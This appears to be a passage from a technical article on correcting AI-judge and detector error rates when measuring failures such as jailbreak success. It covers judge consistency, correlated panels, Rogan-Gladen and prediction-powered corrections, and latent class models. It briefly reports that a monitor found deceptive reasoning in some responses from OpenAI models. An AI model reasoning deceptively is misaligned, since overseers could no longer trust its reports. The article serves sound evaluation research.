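Real detectors make both random and repeated errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict. The median across questions was about 5%, but some questions came close to an even split. The test was hard because the two answers were deliberately similar in quality. Their order also varied between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for whichever answer appeared first.

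Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts would match the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. This helps show how many verdicts are needed for a stable result, but it measures agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the stability of judges' scores with their agreement with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA agreed less with people. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

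Lowering a judge's temperature can turn random errors into repeated ones. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the same instructions. When they lowered Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation caused by the instructions' wording rose nearly fivefold.

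Suppose a judge flags a borderline response 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero, it always picks the more likely verdict, so it always flags the response under the first wording and never under the second. An evaluator who uses only one wording would see perfectly consistent verdicts and have no sign that they depend on the wording.

Averaging over instructions or answer orders can expose a judge's dependence on them, but the evaluator then has to decide how to count ties. Feng and colleagues took four votes per comparison, two with each answer shown first, so a judge that always prefers the first answer produces a two–two tie. Lowering the temperature produced more ties for Qwen, and the estimated effect of this change on accuracy differed by 9.8 percentage points depending on whether a tie counted as no decision or was settled by a coin toss.

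### Does an all-of-*k* rule remove inflation?

Requiring unanimous verdicts is one way to try to exclude flags that occur by chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all *k* evaluations label it harmful. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open-weight models, using two versions of the Llama Guard classifier as judges. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of method, model and judge. For one method, PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that rates based on a single verdict are biased upwards.

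The paper sometimes describes the *k* evaluations as repeated readings of one response and sometimes as involving new responses. They were probably repeated readings, because the success rate did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero. If the responses had been new, some would probably have been refusals, and the all-of-*k* rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The 12 to 24 points therefore seem to measure how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same text, rather than how reliably a jailbreak works.

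That instability does not show that the original rate was too high. Suppose every response is a real failure and a judge catches 85% of them, independently on each reading. The measured success rate is 85% with one reading, but 20% if all 10 readings must flag the response. There are no false alarms for the stricter rule to remove, so it only moves the estimate further below the true rate of 100%. The measured rate could fall in the same way if the responses were harmless and the judge sometimes flagged them, so the evaluator needs trusted labels to tell the two cases apart.

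Requiring unanimous flags helps somewhat when false alarms are random. Requiring two flags on the same response would cut the invented detector's false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.09%, but would also lower its sensitivity from 85% to 72%. By the tenth reading, almost no random false alarms remain, and the rule mostly discards real failures. It never removes a false alarm that the detector repeats on every reading.

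Judge temperature gives another reason to doubt the proposed correction. The paper's introduction says that raising the temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points, but in the results the rates fall. For the Crescendo jailbreak, the all-of-10 rate fell from 86% at temperature zero to 32% at temperature one. The jailbreak and the model under test stayed the same, so the lower rate can't be taken as a better estimate of how often the attack works.

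Monteuuis and colleagues also applied an all-of-*k* rule earlier, when choosing which jailbreaks to keep. Requiring ten flags instead of one at that stage raised the final all-of-10 rate by 12 to 30 points. They interpret this as the stricter rule selecting unambiguously harmful responses. The rule could also select harmless responses that the judge flags every time, since those would pass both stages.

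The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results section refers to a set of only ten prompts, but an appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed outcome moves a single run's rate by ten percentage points. In one group of tests, the rates spanned 50 percentage points across random seeds.

### Panels of judges share mistakes

Evaluators often replace repeated readings by one judge with a vote among several models, in the hope that each will make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the judges err on the same items. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ, then *k* judges are worth

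effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of judges is the actual number divided by the same design effect that applied to repeated responses earlier. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if their errors are identical.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one statement followed from another. For each item, the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time.

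In practice, the panel barely beat its best judge on that data set, scoring 72.0% against 71.8%, and did worse than the best judge on two others. An evaluator needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, so without them a panel may still be safer than picking one judge blindly. These tests measured language understanding rather than safety, and correlations may differ between tasks.

More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

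Treating several judges' votes on the same pair as separate evidence can make a difference between systems look more certain than it is. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, each judged by ten smaller judges, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Mixing strong and weak judges can give a panel more independent votes, but not necessarily better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the panel's effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3%. The number of effective votes reflects only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of poor judges can score well on it if their errors are independent.

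Safety judges can share mistakes too. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The paper also tested each judge on the responses that all the others had misread. Judges that were right on 51–59% of all responses were right on only 17–30% of these. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have been about the same on both sets. The judges' average scores had no clear relationship with human ratings either.

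Panels are more useful for cancelling differences in strictness between judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models scored one another's responses for quality. With one response per question and a single judge, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score on a general conversation test. Adding questions or responses would not reduce this part of the variance, because a lenient judge is lenient on all of them.

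Zhu and colleagues therefore rotated the judges, so that each scored an equal share of the responses. This cancels each judge's average leniency relative to the panel without requiring all five to read every response. With five judge calls per question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repeated tests when a single judge did the scoring, compared with 20% when the judges rotated. Because the target was the panel's average, any leniency that all five judges share remains in the score.

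## How can labelled examples correct the rate?

An evaluator who has measured a detector's sensitivity and specificity on a labelled calibration set can estimate the true failure rate from the apparent one. The correction is one line of algebra. Calculating its uncertainty and checking whether the labelled examples suit the data are harder.

### Running the formula backwards

The apparent rate equals (1 − specificity) + *J* × true rate, where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Solving for the true rate gives

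true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / *J*

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a system with no failures would still produce. Dividing by *J* then rescales the result, because each extra percentage point in the failure rate raises the flag rate by only *J* percentage points.

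Suppose the calibration set for the invented evaluation contains 100 failures and 400 non-failures, and the detector flagged 85 of the failures and 12 of the non-failures. Sensitivity is 85%, specificity is 97% and *J* is 0.82. The corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.82, or 4.5%, which is the true rate.

A real calibration set would rarely reproduce the detector's error rates so exactly, and the interval has to allow for that. Write *a* for the apparent rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *se* and *sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of verdicts, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of failures and non-failures in the calibration set. The variance is approximately

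[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

The three terms in the brackets are very unequal here:

| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Apparent rate, from 2,000 verdicts | 31% |
| Specificity, from 400 non-failures | 66% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 failures | 3% |

The standard error is 1.22 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 6.9%. Specificity matters most because it applies to the 95% of responses that are not failures. A true specificity of 96% instead of 97% would lower the corrected rate to 3.3%, while a true sensitivity of 75% instead of 85% would raise it only to 5.1%.

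A corrected rate can be very imprecise when the detector's specificity is measured on only a few negatives, as a medical example shows. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimated how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 people, or 5.3%. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94% in 221 infected people and a specificity of 97% in 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on one false positive among the 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives and about −1% with two.

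The interval of 2.1% to 6.9% was calculated as if the 2,000 verdicts were independent, but ten come from each prompt. If the detector's errors are independent, clustering by prompt raises the standard error of the apparent rate from 0.56 to 1.21 points and widens the corrected interval to 1.0–8.0%. The choice of prompts then accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the corrected rate, so adding prompts would narrow the interval more than adding labels. Calibration labels also need to be clustered by prompt when several come from the same one.

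### Estimates below zero

The correction gives a negative estimate whenever the apparent rate is lower than the detector's false-alarm rate. If a safer chatbot produced 50 flags in 2,000 responses, or 2.5%, the invented detector's error rates would put its true rate at −0.6%. This can happen by chance, in the evaluation or in the calibration set, or because the detector's specificity is different for the new chatbot. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as evidence about the inputs, because no true rate could produce the observed flags with those error rates. Evaluators usually report zero, with an interval that starts there. Averaging many estimates after raising the negative ones to zero biases the average upward, because it removes errors in only one direction.

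A weak detector makes the correction much noisier. The variance contains a factor of 1/*J*², so the standard error contains a factor of 1/*J*. The invented detector's *J* of 0.82 multiplies the standard error by 1.2, a *J* of 0.4 by 2.5, and a *J* of 0.1 by 10. At *J* = 0 the flags carry no information about the failures, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

A corrected rate can therefore be less accurate than the raw one, as Greiner showed in 2003 for disease surveys. In the invented evaluation, the raw rate is 2.2 points too high and the correction has a standard error of 1.2 points, so correcting is worthwhile. If the calibration set had only 80 non-failures, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the raw rate would typically be about as close to the truth as the corrected one.

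The simple interval also fails when the calibration set is small or the detector makes no mistakes on it. If the detector had flagged none of the 400 non-failures, the formula would treat its specificity as known to be exactly 100%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an adjusted interval from veterinary statistics. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the verdicts. The evaluator then repeats the calculation with these counts, shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 100%. For the invented data, this gives 1.9–6.8%, close to the simple interval.

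Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in simulations with 1,000 verdicts, 200 calibration labels and a judge whose two kinds of error had rates of 10% and 30%. The interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel.

### Which responses should people label?

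Since specificity contributes most of the uncertainty when failures are rare, most of the labels should go to non-failures. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*a* − 1) × √[(1 − *sp*) / (1 − *se*)]

For the invented evaluation this ratio is about 6.2, so 500 labels should cover about 69 failures and 431 non-failures. The standard error would then be 1.20 points. The 100 and 400 used above give 1.22, so finding the exact optimum is not worth much effort, but an even split wastes labels because it gives 1.43. The error rates in the formula are unknown at the start, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of about ten responses of each kind.

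Evaluators don't know which responses are failures until someone labels them. At a true rate of 4.5%, people would need to read about 2,200 random responses to find 100 failures, which is more than the whole evaluation contains. Reading only flagged responses would be quicker, but it would find only failures the detector caught, so the measured sensitivity would be 100% whatever its real value. Evaluators can instead use known failures from an older data set if they assume the detector is equally likely to catch old and new failures.

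An evaluator who has people label 500 random responses could also ignore the detector and report the share of failures among those 500. The standard error would be 0.93 points, lower than the corrected rate's 1.22. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people alone with the same number of human labels. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 4.5%, the invented detector would give a less precise estimate than people alone, even with unlimited verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' responses, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did.

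### Starting from the labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels differently. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then uses the detector to check whether that sample was unusual.

Suppose people label 500 of the 2,000 responses, chosen at random, and find 20 failures, or 4.0%. The detector had flagged 30 of these 500, or 6.0%, and 104 of the other 1,500, or 6.9%. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly fewer failures than the rest, so the estimate should go up. The basic method adds the whole difference in flag rates:

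4.0% + (6.9% − 6.0%) = 4.9%

This amounts to taking the detector's flag rate on the larger set and subtracting the amount by which its flag rate exceeded the true failure rate on the labelled set. The result is unbiased however bad the detector is, because an excess of flags that is the same in both sets cancels. But many flags are wrong, so an extra flag is weaker evidence than an extra failure, and adding the whole difference between the two sets' flag rates to the labelled failure rate adds noise.

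A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight λ chosen to minimise the variance:

estimate = labelled failure rate + λ × (flag rate on the other responses − flag rate on the labelled ones)

For yes-or-no verdicts, the best λ is the product of two numbers. The first is how much a flag raises the chance of failure. In the labelled sample, 17 of the 30 flagged responses were failures, compared with 3 of the 470 unflagged ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. The second is the share of all responses that have no label, here 75%. This makes λ 0.42, and the estimate becomes 4.0% + 0.42 × 0.93%, or 4.4%. With a useless detector, λ would be near zero and the estimate would be close to the failure rate from the labels alone.

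The next table gives the expected standard error of each method with 500 random labels and the invented detector, treating responses as independent.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.27 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1.06 |
| Labels alone | 0.93 |
| PPI++ | 0.75 |

With PPI++, adding the detector's verdicts on 1,500 responses improves the estimate as much as adding about 270 labels would, but with the other two methods, adding the verdicts makes the estimate worse than using the labels alone.

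Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for the three methods that use the detector. In large samples, Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than basic prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. Rogan-Gladen loses precision because it uses the labels only to measure the detector's error rates. It ignores the fact that 20 of the 500 labelled examples were failures, which is direct evidence about the failure rate. A maximum-likelihood method that models the same error rates but also uses this evidence matches the precision of PPI++.

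In their simulations, which used 2,000 responses and between 20 and 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the basic method. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both kinds of response (*J* = 0.2), Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They found the same pattern on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using labels for only 10% of the votes in each comparison (40 to 50 votes). PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless for estimating a percentage. The judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and none of the simulated rates was below 10%, so these ratios between the two methods' interval widths would not apply to a good detector of rare failures.

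### Can one calibration set serve several evaluations?

PPI++ needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of the evaluation, or at least to have the same failure rate. The calibration set of 100 failures and 400 non-failures badly violates this condition, because 20% of its responses are failures. With that set, basic prediction-powered inference would estimate the invented chatbot's failure rate at 7.3%, and PPI++ at about 11.5%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 4.5%, because it uses only the detector's two error rates from the calibration set.

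Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when the calibration data and the test data have different failure rates. They show that this holds provided that the chance of a flag depends only on whether the response is a failure. In their simulation, they held the true rate at 50% and moved the calibration set's rate between 25% and 75%. Every estimator they tested became biased except Rogan-Gladen. In principle, then, an evaluator could label one set of responses and use it for every later model.

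*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the chance of a flag also depends on which model wrote the response. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, so it was known whether each response was correct. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

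On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it may have been no better than chance. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
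| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' rates with Qwen's labels put the models in the wrong order with high confidence. When the correction uses the same detector error rates for both models, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*, so the correction can't change which model comes out ahead. The raw verdicts already had the order wrong, and the correction made the raw difference about 2.6 times as large. PPI++ recovered the right order, but its interval still missed the true difference.

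Fiedler also derives the size of the bias for a single model. Rewritten for failures, the bias from borrowing another model's error rates is

[true rate × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed *J*

When failures are rare, the second term dominates. The second chatbot from an earlier section also fails 4.5% of the time, but its long refusals raise the detector's false-alarm rate from 3% to 6%, so its apparent rate is 9.6%. Correcting this with the first chatbot's calibration set gives 8.0%, which is still 3.5 points too high. The correction widens the gap between the two chatbots from 2.9 points to 3.5, even though both fail equally often.

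Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. In the biology test, the difference was 0.29 with an interval of 0.13 to 0.46, a clear warning against using a shared correction. But a shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

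The same problem appeared in simulations with a true gap of 5 points between the models. When the judge had a *J* of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts. PPI++ stayed comparatively accurate, but only because it used separate labels for each model. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses one model's labels and its weight is set to make it unbiased for another model, it becomes Rogan-Gladen.

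These results are compatible with the position of Lee and colleagues, who state their assumption and list response length, style and prompt type as things that could break it. The disagreement is over how often the assumption holds. The earlier evidence from jailbreak judges and financial summaries suggests that error rates often differ between systems, so separate calibration is the safer default for comparing models. Checking the assumption takes labels from every model, so reuse then saves much less labelling than intended. Sharing a calibration is easier to defend when the same chatbot answers two versions of a prompt. The teacher and nurse versions had apparent rates of 6.7% and 10.8%, and dividing the 4.1-point difference by 0.82 recovers the true difference of 5 points.

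Evaluators can also let error rates vary between groups while sharing some information between them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of AI-written text on more than five million web pages. The model estimates specificity separately by language, domain type, text length and how central a site is in the web's network of links. It carries the uncertainty in these error rates into the final interval, and estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

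Visokay and colleagues also found an easy source of labels. Very few pages from before 2022 contain AI-written text, so almost every flag on those pages is a false alarm. Newer pages might differ from these, so they allowed the detector's error rates to change after that period. Evaluators of chatbots could look for a similar set of responses that are almost certainly not failures.

### Precision, sensitivity and the unflagged responses

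Developers often describe a detector by its precision and its sensitivity, which they usually call recall, and leave out its specificity. These two numbers are enough to correct a rate. The responses that are both failures and flagged make up a share of the total equal to apparent rate × precision, and also to true rate × sensitivity. Therefore

true rate = apparent rate × precision / sensitivity

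In the invented evaluation, 6.7% × 0.575 / 0.856 gives 4.5%. (The sensitivity here is 77 of 90, the rounded count in the first section's table.)

Multiplying by precision alone gives 3.85%, the share of responses that are failures the detector caught. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts its rate this way, so the result leaves out every failure the judge missed.

Correcting for precision but not sensitivity can reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. Suppose a judge flags 40% of responses under one method, with precision and sensitivity both at 50%, and 30% under another, with both at 90%. The true rates are 40% and 30%, but multiplying by precision alone gives 20% and 27%.

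According to AEI, a US think tank, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reported deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. It also gave the precision (81%) and sensitivity (84%) of the monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning. If the two rates are shares of flagged responses, the formula barely changes them, to 4.6% and 2.0%, because precision and sensitivity are almost equal.

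But it isn't safe to apply one precision figure to both models, because precision falls as failures become rarer. If the 81% came from o3's responses, the false-alarm rate would be just under 1%. If that rate were the same for GPT-5-thinking, that model's true rate would be about 1.4% and the monitor's precision on it about 55%. The improvement over o3 would then be larger than the published figures imply. An evaluator should therefore measure precision on the flags from each evaluation, which is usually practical because there are few of them.

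The precision estimate also depends on which flags are labelled. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines a detector of unsupported assertions under several prompting conditions. Under one condition, the detector's precision was 67% on a set of hard cases and 96% in a representative audit. Multiplying a flag rate by the first figure would reduce it by a third, while multiplying by the second would reduce it by only 4%. Across conditions, precision in the representative audit ranged from 79% to 97%, although each figure is based on only 18 to 34 flags.

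Measuring sensitivity requires labels for some unflagged responses, which should be chosen at random. In the invented evaluation, people could label all 134 flagged responses and 366 of the 1,866 unflagged ones, 500 in total. Suppose they confirm 77 of the flags and find 3 failures among the unflagged responses. Each labelled unflagged response represents 1,866 / 366, or about 5.1, unflagged responses, so the 3 failures represent about 15. The estimated failure rate is (77 + 15) / 2,000, or 4.6%, and the detector's estimated sensitivity is 77 / 92, or about 84%.

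The estimate of missed failures is imprecise because it rests on only 3 failures. Its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 45, which puts the rate among these 2,000 responses between 4.0% and 6.1%. Even so, this is a better use of 500 labels than a simple random sample. The expected standard error for the chatbot's underlying rate, calculated as in the table above, is 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for PPI++ with random labels. It is lower because the flagged group contains most of the failures, and labelling the whole group removes the uncertainty about how many it contains.

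If the detector gives a score as well as a verdict, evaluators can also use the score to decide which responses to label. Responses that just missed the threshold probably include more failures than other unflagged responses, so evaluators should label a larger share of them. They must then weight each labelled response by one over its chance of selection. Chen and colleagues propose this form of estimator for cases where errors depend on the example. Every response needs some chance of selection, because failures in a group that nobody samples cannot enter the estimate. Labellers shouldn't see the detector's verdict, because it might influence their own.

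### Correcting an any-of-*k* rate

None of these methods directly corrects the share of prompts that fail at least once. That share depends on how failures are spread over prompts, so a corrected mean of 4.5% is compatible with an any-of-10 rate from 4.5% to 45%. The evaluator also cannot correct the any-of-10 rate by putting it into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the error rates for single responses. The invented detector flags at least one response for about 65 of the 200 prompts, or 32%, and the formula would turn this into 36%, although the true any-of-10 rate is 9%.

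The correction needs the detector's error rates on whole prompts. If errors are independent, specificity is the 74% calculated earlier (0.97¹⁰), and sensitivity depends on how often a failing prompt fails. Sensitivity is 89% for a prompt with one failure in ten and almost 100% for one that always fails. It averages about 94% over the actual mix of these two kinds of prompt, and the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a corrected rate of 9%. The evaluator wouldn't know the mix, but any sensitivity between 89% and 100% gives a corrected rate between 8% and 10%.

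Specificity is a much bigger problem, because raising it to the tenth power magnifies any error. If the single-response specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the corrected any-of-10 rate would be below zero. If it were 98%, the rate would be about 19%. The specificity estimate from the calibration set of 400 non-failures has a standard error of 0.85 points, so both values are consistent with the data.

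A more general approach uses the number of flags on each prompt instead of a single yes or no. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to more than two categories with a table of the probability of each verdict for each true category. Here the true category would be the number of failures in ten responses, and the verdict would be the number of flags. If the detector's errors are independent, the evaluator can calculate the table from sensitivity and specificity, then find the proportions of prompts with each number of failures that best explain the observed flag counts. Lee and colleagues warn that such corrections need enough examples in every category, and suggest merging rare categories or assuming some structure.

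In the invented evaluation, the flag counts easily reveal the eight prompts that always fail, because each has about eight or nine flags. No statistical method can reliably use these counts to detect the ten prompts that failed once. Without their failures, the expected number of prompts with exactly one flag would fall only from 48 to about 44, a change smaller than the chance variation in that count, which is about six either way.

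Having people label all 134 flagged responses corrects most of the error with modest effort. It removes the false alarms and leaves about 16 or 17 prompts with at least one confirmed failure, or 8%. This is a lower bound, because the detector has a 15% chance of missing a prompt that failed once. Dividing the eight or nine prompts with a single confirmed failure by 0.85 gives about ten, and adding the eight that always fail brings the estimate back to 9%. Prompts with two or more failures need almost no adjustment, because the detector would miss both of two failures only about 2% of the time.

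That last step again assumes independent errors. If the detector misses every failure on certain prompts, they have no confirmed failures, and no calculation from the flags can identify those prompts. To guard against this, the evaluator can have people read one random unflagged response from each of the roughly 183 remaining prompts. They would catch any prompt that always fails, and about half of those that fail half the time.

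For the all-of-10 rate, the evaluator should check the unflagged responses to prompts with many flags. The detector flags all ten responses for only about two of the eight prompts that always fail. Dividing the measured rate by 20%, the detector's chance of flagging all ten responses to such a prompt, would correct it on average, but each additional prompt flagged ten times would then raise the estimate by 2.5 points. The eight prompts have only about 12 unflagged responses, and reading them is enough to determine whether those prompts always fail.

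## What can be done without trusted labels?

Every correction in the last section used human labels. Sometimes an evaluator has none, because judging the responses takes an expert or because they are in too many languages. The methods below replace some or all of the labels with assumptions, and their estimates are reliable only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

### Why one detector is not enough

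The detector in the invented evaluation flagged 6.7% of responses. The chatbot actually fails 4.5% of the time, and the detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. But the detector would flag the same share if the chatbot failed 2% of the time and the specificity were 94.9%, since 0.85 × 2% + 0.051 × 98% ≈ 6.7%. It would also do so if the chatbot never failed and the specificity were 93.3%.

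Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe the same problem in veterinary testing. One test on one population gives one observed figure, but the evaluator needs three: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Statisticians call the true rate non-identifiable in this case. Collecting more responses makes the 6.7% more precise but does not show which explanation is right.

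If the detector is better than chance, its false-alarm rate can't exceed its overall flag rate of 6.7%, so its specificity must be at least 93.3%. The true failure rate could still be anything from zero upwards.

Repeating each prompt ten times would show that the detector flags eight prompts about 85% of the time and the rest about 3% of the time, but not how often the chatbot actually fails on those eight. The chatbot might always fail on them while the detector misses 15% of the failures, or it might fail 85% of the time while the detector misses nothing.

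### Two detectors and two populations

A second detector adds information because real failures tend to set off both. Latent class models use this agreement. They treat the truth about each response as an unobserved ("latent") category and look for the failure rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. If the detectors err independently, the share of responses that both flag is

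sensitivity A × sensitivity B × true rate + false-alarm rate A × false-alarm rate B × (1 − true rate)

The shares flagged by A alone, by B alone and by neither have similar formulas. Together with the share flagged by both, they add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent figures. The unknowns are one failure rate per population and two error rates per detector.

| Design | Independent figures | Unknowns |
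|---|---|---|
| One detector, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two detectors, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two detectors, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter worked out the case with two detectors and two populations in 1980. Suppose the evaluator adds a detector B, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and a second group of requests on which the chatbot fails 40% of the time. The expected verdicts are:

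| | Both flag | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original requests** | 3.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 90.9% |
| **Harder requests** | 27.2% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 58.2% |

On the original requests, A flags 6.7% of responses, B flags 5.5%, and both flag 3.1%. Unrelated flags would coincide on 0.4%, so most of the 3.1% must come from real failures. Solving the six equations recovers both failure rates and all four error rates. The equations also have a mirror-image solution with failure rates of 95.5% and 60%, in which both detectors are worse than chance. The verdicts cannot rule this out, so the evaluator has to decide which category means "failure". *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a similar model to language-model judges, makes this choice by agreement with the majority vote.

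The method rests on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out for two blood tests:

- **Different failure rates.** The two populations must not fail equally often.
- **Equal detector errors.** Each detector must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- **Conditional independence.** Among true failures, a flag from one detector must not change the chance of a flag from the other, and the same must hold among non-failures.

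The two groups' failure rates need to differ by a lot. With 2,000 independent responses in each group, the standard error of the 4.5% estimate is roughly 0.6 percentage points if the other group fails 40% of the time, 1.2 points if it fails 9.5% of the time, as the nurse version did, and nearly 5 points if it fails 5.5% of the time. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, researchers testing African livestock for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, had planned to treat live and slaughtered animals as two populations. The two groups had such similar rates that the researchers merged them and relied on outside information instead.

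A detector is less likely to have the same error rates on two populations if they are very different. Ordinary requests and jailbreak attempts would differ greatly in failure rate, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy also varies between attacks. If detector A's specificity fell to 90% on the harder requests, the method would estimate failure rates of 5.1% and 45% instead of 4.5% and 40%.

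Conditional independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose the detectors tend to miss the same subtle failures, so that both miss 10% of failures instead of the 3% expected by chance. The estimated rates drop to 4.1% and 36%, and A's estimated sensitivity rises from 85% to 94%, because the data contain no evidence of the failures that neither detector caught. Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If both detectors flag the same 1% of harmless responses, the model counts many of these as failures and estimates the original rate at 5.9%.

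In both cases the wrong answer fits the six observed figures perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. Checking the assumption requires more independent figures than unknowns. Four detectors on one population give 15 independent figures for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the model against.

Medical examples show that the errors can be large. Lewis and Torgerson analysed three tests on 200 subjects and estimated a prevalence of 36.2% when they allowed two of the tests to be correlated on diseased subjects, but 18.3% when they assumed independence. They also cite one of the few checks against a known truth, in which a latent class model of three tests estimated a prevalence of 42% when the true prevalence was 54%, and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

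Machine-learning classifiers can produce similar errors. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the Hui-Walter method to two classifiers of breast tumours. Its estimates of the rates in the two populations were 81.9% and 3.5%, but the true rates were 63.5% and 12.2%. The two classifiers were trained on the same data, so they may well have made the same mistakes.

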